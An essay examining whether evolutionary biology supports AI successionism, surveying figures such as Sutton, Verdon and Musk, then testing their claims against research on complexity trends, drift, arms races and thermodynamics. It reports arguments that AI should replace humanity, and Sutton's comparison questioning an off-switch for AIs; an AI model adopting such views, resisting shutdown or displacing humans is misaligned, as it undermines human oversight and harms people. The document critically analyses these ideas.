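# Does evolutionary biology support the idea that intelligence is destined to advance?

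## What do AI successionists claim about evolution?

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should replace humanity as the dominant or only intelligent life, or that people should accept it if this happens. Its supporters include a few prominent computer scientists and technology founders. Some of them argue that intelligent machines come next in the history of life, which began as single cells, later produced animals with brains, and later still produced a species that does mathematics and builds computers. On this account, the end of human dominance would continue a process several billion years old, and resisting it would make little sense.

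AI successionism is older than the term. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would take over from the people who built them, and asked readers to think of those machines as offspring. He borrowed a model from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals and that organic molecules such as DNA later took over from the clay as carriers of heredity. Moravec thought a second takeover had already begun, with culture and machines displacing DNA.

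Committed successionists are probably few. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says their number is small but that they sit in "stations of great influence".

### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the evolutionary case for replacement runs like this:

1. The history of life shows a trend towards greater intelligence.
2. Something lawlike causes the trend, so it will go on.
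3. AI is the next stage of the trend.
4. The replacement of humanity is therefore inevitable, or at least natural.
5. What is inevitable or natural is acceptable, or even good.

Successionists tend to assert two or three steps of their argument and leave the listener to supply the rest. The steps need different kinds of evidence. Fossils and the brains of living animals can help show whether there is a trend and what causes it. The way companies build AI can help show whether AI continues that trend. The claim that replacement is inevitable is a forecast about politics and technology as much as biology. The last step is a moral claim, which fossils can't settle. A trend could also be natural without being inevitable, just as smallpox was a natural disease that vaccination ended.

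### Who asserts which step

Richard Sutton gives the most sweeping version. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the history of the universe into four great stages: dust gives rise to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He sees the newest stage as a shift from replication to design. People, animals and plants replicate, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how the child's intelligence works. Engineers who understood intelligence could change it in new ways and at new speeds, and the AIs they designed might design other AIs without any replication.

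This is a strong statement of step 3, but it fits poorly with the two steps before it. Sutton's sequence contains no trend towards intelligence *within* the history of life, since it puts bacteria and chimpanzees in the same stage. Natural selection also acts only on things that reproduce. If design takes over from replication, whatever enlarged brains in the past will not be what advances AI, so biological evolution can't explain why the stages would continue. Sutton does not seem to think it needs to. He calls succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable, but he bases this on a separate four-part argument about human disunity and the rewards of intelligence. He urges people to think positively about succession, partly because he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". He also says that whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers feels to him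 like a choice, and that change should be voluntary. So the best-known successionist in computer science does not argue that succession is good because it is inevitable.

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an October 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did wrong. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

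The physicist Guillaume Verdon is the clearest defender of the claim that something lawlike is at work. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They treat biological evolution as a special case of a physical principle and intelligence as a faster-acting version of the same thing, and conclude that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". These claims cover the first two steps. The third follows because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. The fifth appears as an aim, to follow the "will of the universe".

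*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also makes a Darwinian-sounding argument that human intelligence and civilisation would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". Humans do owe their existence to a long series of forks, but both branches of a fork can survive. The split that led to humans also led to chimpanzees, which are still here. An argument for permitting forks therefore does not by itself justify permitting replacement. The document never quite says that humans ought to disappear, and its attitude to their survival is closer to indifference.

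Google co-founder Larry Page combined two of the steps in one phrase. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose recollection Futurism repeats, says Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Musk retold the story in an interview published in Chinese on the technology site Huxiu at the start of December 2026, *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序，并回顾与拉里·佩奇决裂* (2026). In his telling, he insisted that the future must include people and not only machine consciousness, Page called him a speciesist for siding with humans, and Musk asked whose side Page was on. Musk gives the quarrel as a reason for founding OpenAI. Both accounts come from listeners, not from Page, so the wording may not be exact. "Speciesism" is a term from animal ethics for unjustified bias towards one's own species. It is a moral accusation, and it would be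 just as strong or weak if evolution had no direction.

Musk's position has changed, at least in tone. He has repeatedly compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Arena's *The Silicon Man* gives the first two examples. In August 2014 Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and called the prospect unfortunate and increasingly probable. In April 2025 he wrote only that humanity "increasingly appears" to be one, without expressing hope or regret. On 5 October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces that post and a response from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace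 humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) also reported a change of framing, but noted that Musk still warns about AI risk.

Marcus's reading looks too strong, because Musk went on to reject the idea that humans should give way to smarter machines. In the December interview, the questioner asked whether the bootloader role was a tragedy or a law of nature. Huxiu reports that Musk answered that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should remain as a safety backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His preferred future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where powerful AIs look after a flourishing humanity.

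### Successionists who do not need evolution

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the movement's main organiser. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) and met employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that shape US government policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued on stage that AI should be a mere tool. A biologist there hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only some people to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company was content for humans not to survive at all, reasoning that AIs learn from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

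Vox describes successionists as people who see AI as the next step in cosmic evolution. Faggella does talk about "cosmic questions", but the argument he made at the symposium is about value and doesn't depend on how life evolved. He argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than any human's, he believes people should let it.

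Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI industry, is more cautious but argues from the same basis. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he lists what would make him more willing to accept AIs as successors: consciousness, separate individuals instead of a hive mind, and an interest in art, science and philosophy beyond their usefulness. He thinks current AI designs may not produce consciousness.

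The two kinds of successionist rely on different claims. Verdon would lose a premise if biologists showed that life has no tendency towards intelligence, but Faggella's argument doesn't need that premise. Faggella's case would fail if AIs turned out to feel nothing, which would not affect Sutton's four stages. Verdon and bayeslord try to join the two kinds of argument. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" superintelligences with no inner life, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage and win out. This would help their case, since natural selection would then guarantee moral worth, but they offer no evidence for it.

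Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label "AI successionism" is too narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley, Torres says, expect and want biological humanity to give way to something else but strongly object to handing the world to separate AIs. They want the successors to be transformed humans, either people merged with machines or minds uploaded to computers. Torres also distinguishes those who want such beings to live alongside ordinary humans from those who want them to take over entirely, but doubts that coexistence would last, because the newcomers would find humans useless and expensive to keep. On that basis Torres groups the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, with the wider camp. That grouping is a stretch, because it rests on Torres's forecast of how posthumans would behave rather than on anything Amodei has endorsed,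 and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that humans should die out.

The underlying distinction is still a good one, and biology makes it more precise. A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants joined by reproduction. Lineages can change, split in two or die out. If people altered their own genes over many generations, their descendants might look nothing like us but would still belong to the human lineage. An AI that engineers build from scratch has no parents in this sense, however much human writing it has learned from. "Mind children" is a metaphor, and anyone who calls AI the next stage of *our* evolution has to explain what connects the stages, other than descent.

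*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critic's essay, suggests that the idea appeals so much to people who build AI because they live with an uncomfortable tension between their work and the harm it might cause. It proposes that stories which relieve this tension, by making the builder a hero on the right side of history, spread better than stories which do not. This may well be true, and it would explain why people believe the five steps, but it would not show that any of them is false.

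### Selection, fitness and drift

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce then become more common. Selection favors traits that help in the organism's current environment, regardless of whether they will help later.

*Fitness* is the number of surviving offspring that an organism of a given type can expect to leave in a given environment. It does not mean strength, health or cleverness. Beff Jezos and bayeslord appeal to a theorem about it by the statistician Ronald Fisher, according to which average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within a population. A small example shows what the theorem does and does not deliver. Suppose that half the bacteria in a dish leave 1.0 descendants each per generation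 and half leave 1.2. Average fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. One generation later the faster type makes up about 54.5% of the dish, and average fitness has risen to about 1.109. When offspring are exact copies of their parents and conditions stay the same, the rise always equals the variance divided by the average:

$$\Delta \bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *w* is fitness and the bar marks an average. The formula has no term for intelligence or any other trait. The faster bacteria might have gained a new ability or lost an old one that used a lot of energy. Fisher's theorem supports a claim about intelligence only if greater intelligence raises fitness, which depends on the animal and where it lives.

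Populations evolve by luck as well as by selection. Change by luck is called *genetic drift*. If a rockfall happens to kill most of the green beetles in a small population, the next generation will contain fewer green beetles, even if being green was no disadvantage. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the proportion of heads tends to be further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. Drift can increase a trait as well as reduce it, so an increase in intelligence in some lineage does not by itself show that selection favoured intelligence there.

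### Trend and progress

An *evolutionary trend* is a sustained change, over many generations, in the average, maximum or minimum of a trait across a group of lineages. The difference between these three is important, but people who say that life has become more intelligent rarely specify which one they mean.

Intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems flexibly across many situations, and brain weight serves as a rough proxy for it. Suppose ten lineages of small animals each start with a one-gram brain. If one lineage reaches eleven grams and the other nine stay the same, the maximum rises from one gram to eleven and the average from one to two, while the minimum stays at one. The average rises by the same amount if all ten lineages go from one gram to two. It can even rise when no brain grows. If five lineages have one-gram brains and five have three-gram brains, and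 the small-brained five die out, the average rises from two grams to three.

A rising maximum is the easiest of these to establish for real life. Three billion years ago nothing on Earth had a brain, and today many animals do. The minimum has not risen, since bacteria still flourish and have no nerve cells. The change in the average depends on whether one counts species or individuals, and on whether one includes all of life, only animals, or only the ancestors of humans. A rising maximum describes only the most intelligent species at each time. To argue that something lawlike pushes life towards intelligence (step 2), a successionist would want to show increases in many separate lineages, and more of them than chance would produce.

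Progress is a trend that someone judges to be an improvement. Fish that colonised dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes over the generations. In some cases selection probably drove this trend, because eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use a lot of energy. Whether it was progress depends on what one values, and measuring the fish can't settle that. The same is true of brains getting bigger. When Beff Jezos and bayeslord write of a "higher form of intelligence", they are making a value judgement by calling it "higher". Page at least separated the factual claim from the value judgement. Biologists can investigate whether digital life is a "natural" next step, but whether it is "desirable" needs its own argument.

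## Does life become more complex because something drives it to?

Biologists have argued for two centuries about whether life tends to grow more complex. The answer matters to successionists because a general drive towards complexity would be an obvious candidate for the lawlike cause in step 2 of their argument. In this debate, complexity means the number of different kinds of parts in an organism, regardless of what the parts do. By this definition, a broken car is as complex as a working one.

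The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, gave a good reason for defining complexity so narrowly. Earlier biologists had ranked organisms roughly by their resemblance to people and called the ranking "complexity", which guaranteed a trend with humans at the top. Counting parts might show that humans are not unusually complex.

The most complex organisms alive today clearly have more kinds of parts than anything alive three billion years ago, but biologists disagree about the cause. The best-known count for animals as a whole uses types of cell, such as muscle cells and nerve cells, and the highest number found in any animal has risen since animals first appeared. McShea doubted the details of this count, because biologists have studied the cells of vertebrates much more closely than those of other animals and so tell more types apart.

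### Gould's floor

In his 1996 book *Full House*, the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life can become more complex without anything driving it to. Life began with cells about as simple as a living thing can be. A lineage that simple could stay as it was or become more complex, but it couldn't become simpler and survive. Gould compared evolution to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement, with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter without aiming for it, because the wall blocks the other way. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Gould thought descendants could just as easily become simpler as more complex.

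A toy example shows how much a floor can do. Suppose 1,000 lineages all start at a complexity of zero. At each step every lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down by one, except that a downward step from zero has no effect. After 100 steps the average is about 8 and the highest lineage is at about 33. After 10,000 steps the average is about 80 and the highest about 330. The average grows with the square root of the number of steps, *n*:

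$$\text{average} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

The most likely values stay near the floor throughout. After 100 steps, about two thirds of the lineages are still below 10. After 10,000 steps, only about 8% are below 10, but no other range of ten values contains more lineages.

Biologists call this a *passive trend*, which arises because lineages vary in all directions but cannot go below some minimum. In a *driven trend*, increases are more frequent or more successful than decreases across most lineages. Both kinds raise the average as well as the maximum, so a rise in average complexity does not refute Gould. Gould came to accept this. The journalist Robert Wright, a long-standing critic of Gould, points out in Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002) that *Full House* concedes that both the maximum and the average may rise, and denies only that random growth amounts to progress.

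In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould (1995) preferred to look at the most common level of complexity, which he said has never changed. He also said that life consisted only of single cells for five-sixths of its history. Both points are a serious problem for the idea that a strong drive acts on every lineage. Bacteria can reproduce in hours or less, so they have had far more generations than any animal to respond to such a drive, yet they are still bacteria. Gould's observations are less of a problem for the idea of a weak drive, or one that acts only on some lineages.

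An online critique, *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, objects that organisms can't become more complex just by chance, because extra parts use energy and natural selection will remove them unless they bring some benefit. Both reasons are correct, but they don't refute Gould's argument. Selection can act on every change and still produce a passive trend, as long as it favours increases in complexity in some lineages about as often as it favours decreases in others.

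A floor can produce a large rise from zero even when the odds are tilted against complexity. If each lineage in the toy example has a 49% chance of stepping up and a 51% chance of stepping down, in the long run the average settles at about 24 and the highest of 1,000 lineages is at about 170. The same critique calls it absurd for Gould to suggest that most lineages might have a slight tendency to become simpler, since life that started simple had to become more complex first. The example shows that such a tendency doesn't rule out that initial rise.

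*Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, a hostile forum post, points out that the evolutionary theorist George Williams made a similar case thirty years before Gould. In 1966, Williams suggested that all organisms above the level of the simpler invertebrates may carry about the same amount of meaningful information in their cell nuclei.

### Telling passive trends from driven ones

Gould showed that a passive trend could explain the rise in complexity, but he didn't show that it does. McShea devised three tests that can help determine whether the trend is passive or driven.

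One way to test for a drive is to track the simplest members of a group. If a drive is pushing every lineage towards greater complexity, the group's minimum level should rise. If the trend is passive, the minimum should stay about the same. A rising minimum is good evidence of a drive, but a stable one is only weak evidence against one, because a weak drive can also leave a few simple lineages behind. A rising minimum is weaker evidence if the group is shrinking, since the simplest species may just have died out.

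Another test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often complexity increased and how often it decreased. A passive trend should produce roughly equal numbers of each, while a driven trend should produce more increases. For the test to work, the ancestors have to start well above the minimum possible complexity. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, explains that the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex whether or not anything drove them to be.

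The remaining test uses skew, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. Lineages spreading away from a floor cluster near it, with a long tail above. A subgroup far above the floor can spread in both directions, so in a passive trend its distribution should be roughly symmetrical. If the subgroups also have long upward tails, something other than the floor is probably responsible. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) turns this test into a measurement by splitting a whole group's skew into driven and passive portions.

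The answer can differ between a whole group and its subgroups. *Evolutionary Trends* gives a hypothetical case in which every subgroup spreads passively but the group as a whole shows a driven trend, because each new subgroup has a higher minimum complexity. The reverse can also happen, with a passive trend overall while some subgroups are driven toward greater complexity and others toward less. A result for one group of animals therefore can't be assumed to hold for all of life.

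### What backbones, shells and limbs show

McShea tried the ancestor-descendant test on the backbones of mammals. A backbone is more complex the more its vertebrae differ from one another. Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* that McShea measured the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals in six dimensions and compared them with those of their ancestors. The animals came from five groups, which Discover's *Onward and Upward?* lists as squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. About 30 million years separated them from their ancestors. Most comparisons showed no significant change. Among the few that did, decreases were as common as increases.

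This fits a passive trend, but the sample was small. If complexity rose in 55% of lineages and fell in 45%, that bias would probably not show up in about 30 comparisons, yet it would have a large effect over hundreds of millions of years.

A much larger sample gives a more mixed picture. Across 1,136 living mammal species, classified by how many vertebrae each region of the back contains, increases in complexity significantly outnumber decreases. Lineages that are already complex also tend to gain more complexity. Yet skew within subgroups accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the total skew, so most of the trend still looks passive. These figures rely on statistical estimates of ancestral anatomy based on living species, whereas McShea could measure the ancestral bones.

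Fossils suggest that the backbone became more complex in bursts. *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* reports that Katrina Jones and two colleagues tested seven explanations for its history and could easily reject a slow and steady rise. The Stephanie Pierce Lab at Harvard, where they did the work, links the biggest jumps to increases in aerobic capacity, the ability to keep up strenuous activity. One jump came in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals descend, and another in a large branch of placental mammals. If the link is right, selection made these backbones more complex, but for a reason particular to active vertebrates.

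Ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells, had long been a standard example of rising complexity. Walls divided the shell into chambers, and the lines where the walls met the shell grew more intricate as ammonoids evolved. George Boyajian and Tim Lutz measured these lines in 615 genera. Discover reports that the most intricate lines belonged to later ammonoids, but that descendants were as likely to have simpler lines than their ancestors as more complex ones. Genera with complex lines also lasted no longer than the others. But McShea notes that the minimum complexity of the lines rose slightly early in ammonoid history, as expected in a driven trend.

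The best evidence for a drive comes from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and barnacles. Early crustaceans had many pairs of similar limbs, while a modern lobster has different limbs for sensing, chewing, gripping, walking and swimming. *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (Adamowicz et al., 2008) measured limb differentiation in 66 orders and found a clear rise through the fossil record. It also paired extinct groups from more than 250 million years ago with related living ones, and found that complexity had increased in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten or more of the twelve pairs would show an increase only about 2% of the time.

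Adamowicz and colleagues also found that newly appearing orders tended to have more differentiated limbs than their contemporaries, and that orders with less differentiated limbs were more likely to die out. They concluded that the trend was probably driven, which seems reasonable. But early crustaceans may have started close to the minimum for this trait, where the ancestor-descendant test is weakest. The sample also included only free-living crustaceans, which leaves out parasites such as rhizocephalan barnacles, whose adults have lost their segments and limbs altogether. Across more than 500 crustacean features, not just limb types, biologists find an overall trend towards loss, although many individual features show the opposite trend.

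McShea ended his 1996 survey by recommending "an emphatic agnosticism" about whether animals as a whole tend to become more complex. The crustacean and mammal results since then make it harder to argue that such tendencies never exist, but those results come from a few body parts in a few groups, and they conflict with one another.

### A law of rising complexity?

McShea later came to think that complexity does have a built-in tendency to rise, one that doesn't come from natural selection. He and the philosopher Robert Brandon set out the idea in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. Their *zero-force evolutionary law*, or ZFEL, holds that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity will increase on average if no selection or constraint acts on them. Their opening example is a new picket fence. The pickets all look the same at first, but accidents make them different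 over the years, as one gets a stain, another loses a chip of paint and a third grows mould.

Brandon and McShea, in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, give a more biological version. Imagine a reptile with ten teeth, each 20 mm long. At each time step every tooth becomes 1 mm longer or shorter at random. The average length has no tendency to change, but the teeth become less and less alike. The usual measure of how far they spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each random step adds 1 to the expected variance, so after *n* steps:

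$$\text{expected variance} = n$$

After 30 steps the expected variance is 30 square millimetres, and a typical tooth differs from its original length by about 5 mm. Complexity here means how different the parts are from one another, so the row of teeth has become more complex. By the same reasoning, species that start out alike become more diverse.

Unlike Gould, Brandon and McShea expect increases in complexity to outnumber decreases in an undisturbed lineage. That would count as a driven trend on the ancestor-descendant test, even though selection doesn't drive it. But it isn't the law a successionist needs, because the extra complexity need not be useful. A reptile's teeth can become more ragged, for example, without the reptile becoming more intelligent. Brandon and McShea also believe that real organisms are less complex than the ZFEL alone would make them, and infer that natural selection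 has fairly consistently opposed complexity.

Critics have questioned whether the zero force evolutionary law (ZFEL) is a law at all. *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law* (Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2012) describes a population in which half the copies of a gene are one version and half are another. Neither version is better and no mutations occur. Genetic drift will eventually eliminate one of them, so variation falls from its maximum to zero, the opposite of what the ZFEL predicts.

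McShea and Brandon had replied that a lack of new mutations is a constraint, so the law doesn't cover this case. Barrett and colleagues point out that McShea and Brandon also count mutation as a force. Every population either has mutations or lacks them, so a force or a constraint is always present and the law never applies. If they stopped counting mutation as a force, the law would apply to real populations but would be wrong about some of them, because a population with a very low mutation rate will still tend to lose variation if it begins with an even split.

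Their other main objection is to McShea and Brandon's claim that the law holds for all starting conditions. Suppose the average adult is 3 feet 1 inch tall in one population and 6 feet 11 inches in another, and selection pushes each population towards an ideal height picked at random between 3 and 7 feet. The two populations will almost certainly become more alike, although nothing favours similarity itself.

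In his review of *Biology's First Law*, the philosopher Mohan Matthen objects that random events can smooth differences away as well as create them, as when sun and rain fade a mural. Even if life has an underlying tendency towards complexity, nobody knows how strong it is. It might be very weak until selection amplifies it.

Brandon and McShea accept that everything is subject to some constraints, but reply that the law requires only that no forces or constraints act *directly* on diversity or complexity. Selection can still act on each lineage separately. To supply the missing numbers, McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019) derived equations in *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* for how likely complexity is to rise over a given time and by how much. Biologists can subtract this expected change from the actual change and attribute the rest to selection and constraint.

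The tooth example shows how weak the tendency can be. Take two teeth that already differ by 10 mm and let each one change at random as before. After 30 steps, they are almost as likely to have become more alike as less alike. After 1,000 steps, the chance that they differ by more than 10 mm is about 80%, because a difference can grow without limit but can't shrink below zero. The ZFEL therefore has a floor of its own. Barrett and colleagues never disputed that random walks on an open-ended scale drift apart. The equations make that part of the law useful, but they don't show that the law holds everywhere.

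### Arms races

Gould's floor and the ZFEL both explain complexity without natural selection, which many biologists think is the most important cause. In *Evolutionary Progress from Darwin to Dawkins*, Shanahan (2009) traces this view to Darwin, who thought selection tends to make organisms more complex and specialised as well as better adapted. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that each period's inhabitants "have beaten their predecessors in the race for life".

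Richard Dawkins defended a modern version in *Human chauvinism* (1997), his review of *Full House*. He agreed with Gould that evolution isn't directed towards humans, but thought Gould had made his case too easy by choosing a definition of progress that few Darwinians would defend. Dawkins proposed that a lineage makes progress when it accumulates features that work together to suit its way of life. In the evolution of an eye, for example, a patch of light-sensitive cells has to come before a cup that shows where light is coming from, and a lens is useful only once there is something to focus light onto. A random walk is very unlikely to take all of these steps in the right order, whereas selection can favour each one.

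Dawkins argued that competition between lineages keeps the process going. Cheetahs evolve to be faster in response to faster antelopes, whereas weather doesn't adapt to its victims, and faster cheetahs then favour still faster antelopes. The equipment on both sides gets more sophisticated, though neither side necessarily ends up safer or better fed, because its enemies have improved too. Dawkins accepted that these arms races don't last forever, since a mass extinction can wipe out both sides and new competitors then have to start again.

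The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij has done the most to find this pattern in fossils. He calls it *escalation*, and argues that enemies are the most important source of selection over long periods. His favourite evidence comes from seashells. During the age of the dinosaurs, crabs, fish and other predators became better at crushing, peeling and drilling into shells. Snails with thick walls, narrow openings and spines became more common, while those with weaker shells became restricted to places with fewer predators. Fossil shells also carry more scars from attacks that the animals survived. Vermeij thinks that prey often adapt to their predators, while the predators adapt mainly to their own enemies.

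Arms races are the strongest case for a drive because they can push evolution in the same direction for millions of years. They also fall outside the ZFEL, which excludes lineages that exert selection on each other. But an adaptation that helps in an arms race doesn't always add new kinds of parts. A thicker shell has no more parts than a thin one, and a faster antelope has the same bones as a slow one. Sometimes losing a part is an advantage, as when the ancestors of snakes lost their legs. Vermeij's evidence shows that selection can push many lineages the same way for a very long time, but complexity rises only when extra parts give an advantage.

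### Lineages that lost parts

Losing parts is common, and selection often favours it. *Buchnera* is a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, which supply much of what it needs. It has about 600 genes, compared with about 4,300 in its relative *E. coli*. Genes that a free-living bacterium needs become useless inside the host's cells, and mutations then delete them. In small populations, drift can remove even some genes that still help a little.

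Myxozoans are a more dramatic case. They descend from animals related to jellyfish, but they became parasites of fish and worms and shrank to a few cells at some stages of their lives. Most have no gut, muscles or nerves, and for a long time biologists didn't realise that they were animals. They still have stinging capsules like those of jellyfish, which they use to attach to a host. One species, *Henneguya salminicola*, has lost the DNA of its mitochondria, the structures that let other animals use oxygen. Myxozoans have succeeded, with more than 2,000 known species, by losing the organs that make intelligence possible.

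Simplification also occurs in animals that aren't parasites. The palaeontologist Christian Sidor counted skull bones along the line of animals that led to mammals. Between about 250 and 190 million years ago, both the highest and lowest bone counts in this group fell, and the decline seems to have continued in modern mammals. A lower limit on complexity would not make the maximum fall, so this looks like a driven trend towards *less* complexity. Sidor notes that the cause could be a bias in how skulls vary rather than long-term selection.

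These cases rule out a law that pushes every lineage towards greater complexity. They don't show that decreases outnumber increases across life as a whole, because people remember striking examples of both. McShea complained that biologists had spent a century collecting examples of increase without taking a fair sample.

### Complexity without benefit

Even when complexity increases, the organism may gain nothing from it. In *constructive neutral evolution*, parts come to depend on one another by accident. Suppose a company has one worker who can do two jobs, and it hires an identical second worker it doesn't need. If the first then forgets how to do one job and the second forgets the other, the company has become more complex, but only because it now needs two workers to do what one did before.

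Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues showed in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012) how this happened to a pump that cells with nuclei use to make some of their internal compartments acidic. The pump contains a ring of six proteins, which animals build from two kinds of protein. Fungi need three kinds because the gene for one of the two was duplicated in their ancestors more than 800 million years ago.

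The team compared 139 modern proteins to work out what their ancestors were probably like, then made the ancestral genes and put them into yeast. Yeast with a broken pump can't grow in food that contains a lot of calcium. The protein from before the duplication restored growth in yeast that lacked either of its two modern descendants, so it could do both of their jobs. After the duplication, each version could do only one. Each had lost the ability to fit next to some of its neighbours in the ring, and because they had lost different abilities, the cell now needed both.

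Very small changes were enough. Finnigan and colleagues took the older protein and added single mutations that had occurred in its descendants. One mutation destroyed its ability to do the first job, and another greatly weakened its ability to do the second. They found no sign that the more complex ring does anything new, though they couldn't rule out every small benefit. They also didn't know how many other molecular machines arose this way, but Joseph Thornton, who led the work, expected to find more. In the University of Chicago's *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012), he attributes such machines to "tinkering, degradation, and good luck".

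Selection did not favour the third protein when it appeared. It kept the protein only once the others could no longer do its job, because any yeast that lost it was then at a disadvantage. An essential part is therefore poor evidence that complexity brought an advantage. Someone who looked only at modern yeast would see three essential proteins and might wrongly assume that three work better than two, and the same mistake is easy to make with larger organs.

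### Why complexity is not intelligence

The fungal pump also shows how little complexity has to do with intelligence. Humans have a simpler version of it than yeast does, as the science writer Carl Zimmer points out in *Resurrecting Evolution to Solve an 800 Million Year Old Puzzle*. A lungfish also has far more DNA in each cell than we do, but nobody would take either difference as a sign that yeast or lungfish are more intelligent.

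A brain needs several kinds of cell, so an animal has to reach some minimum of complexity before it can be intelligent. Beyond that, extra parts can go into any part of the body, such as the limbs of crustaceans or the elaborate feathery tentacles of fan worms. McShea compares the human brain to those tentacles. The brain is surely complex, but so is any highly specialised organ, and he knew of no reliable evidence that the human body as a whole is more complex than that of other animals. He also argued that biologists have to measure complexity and intelligence separately to find out whether the two go together, because treating brains as the mark of complexity assumes that they do.

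So a successionist could be right that life is driven to become more complex and still lack evidence for a trend in intelligence. Complexity and intelligence can even move in opposite directions. The lineage that led to humans lost skull bones over tens of millions of years, and some of its descendants later evolved much larger brains within that simpler skull.

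## Does physics push matter towards intelligence?

Even if natural selection doesn't generally favour complexity, more basic physical laws might. Some successionists look for such a tendency in thermodynamics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and energy. Its second law holds that disorder in a closed system tends to increase. This doesn't rule out living things, because the Earth isn't a closed system. Sunlight flows in and heat flows out, and order can grow in one place as long as disorder grows by more somewhere else, as when a freezer makes ice and warms the kitchen. Physics therefore allows brains to evolve, but the successionist argument requires the stronger claim that physics favours their evolution.

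### Matter that absorbs energy

The physicist Jeremy England studies collections of particles that an outside force keeps pushing. Some arrangements absorb energy from the force better than others. The energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and once they release it as heat, they are unlikely to return to the old one. Over time the particles may settle into arrangements that look well suited to the force. England calls this *dissipative adaptation*. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), a paper from his group, stresses that the process needs neither self-copying nor natural selection.

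The idea rests on an equation that compares a process with the same process run backwards:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{Q/kT}$$

Here *Q* is the heat released and *kT* is a measure of the energy of molecules' random motion at temperature *T*. A change that releases ten times *kT* is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal. At twenty times *kT*, the ratio is nearly 500 million.

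But as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out, a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. A burning book releases a lot of heat, which makes the fire hard to undo but doesn't show how likely it was to start. Ash and smoke never turn back into a book, yet most books sit on shelves for decades without catching fire.

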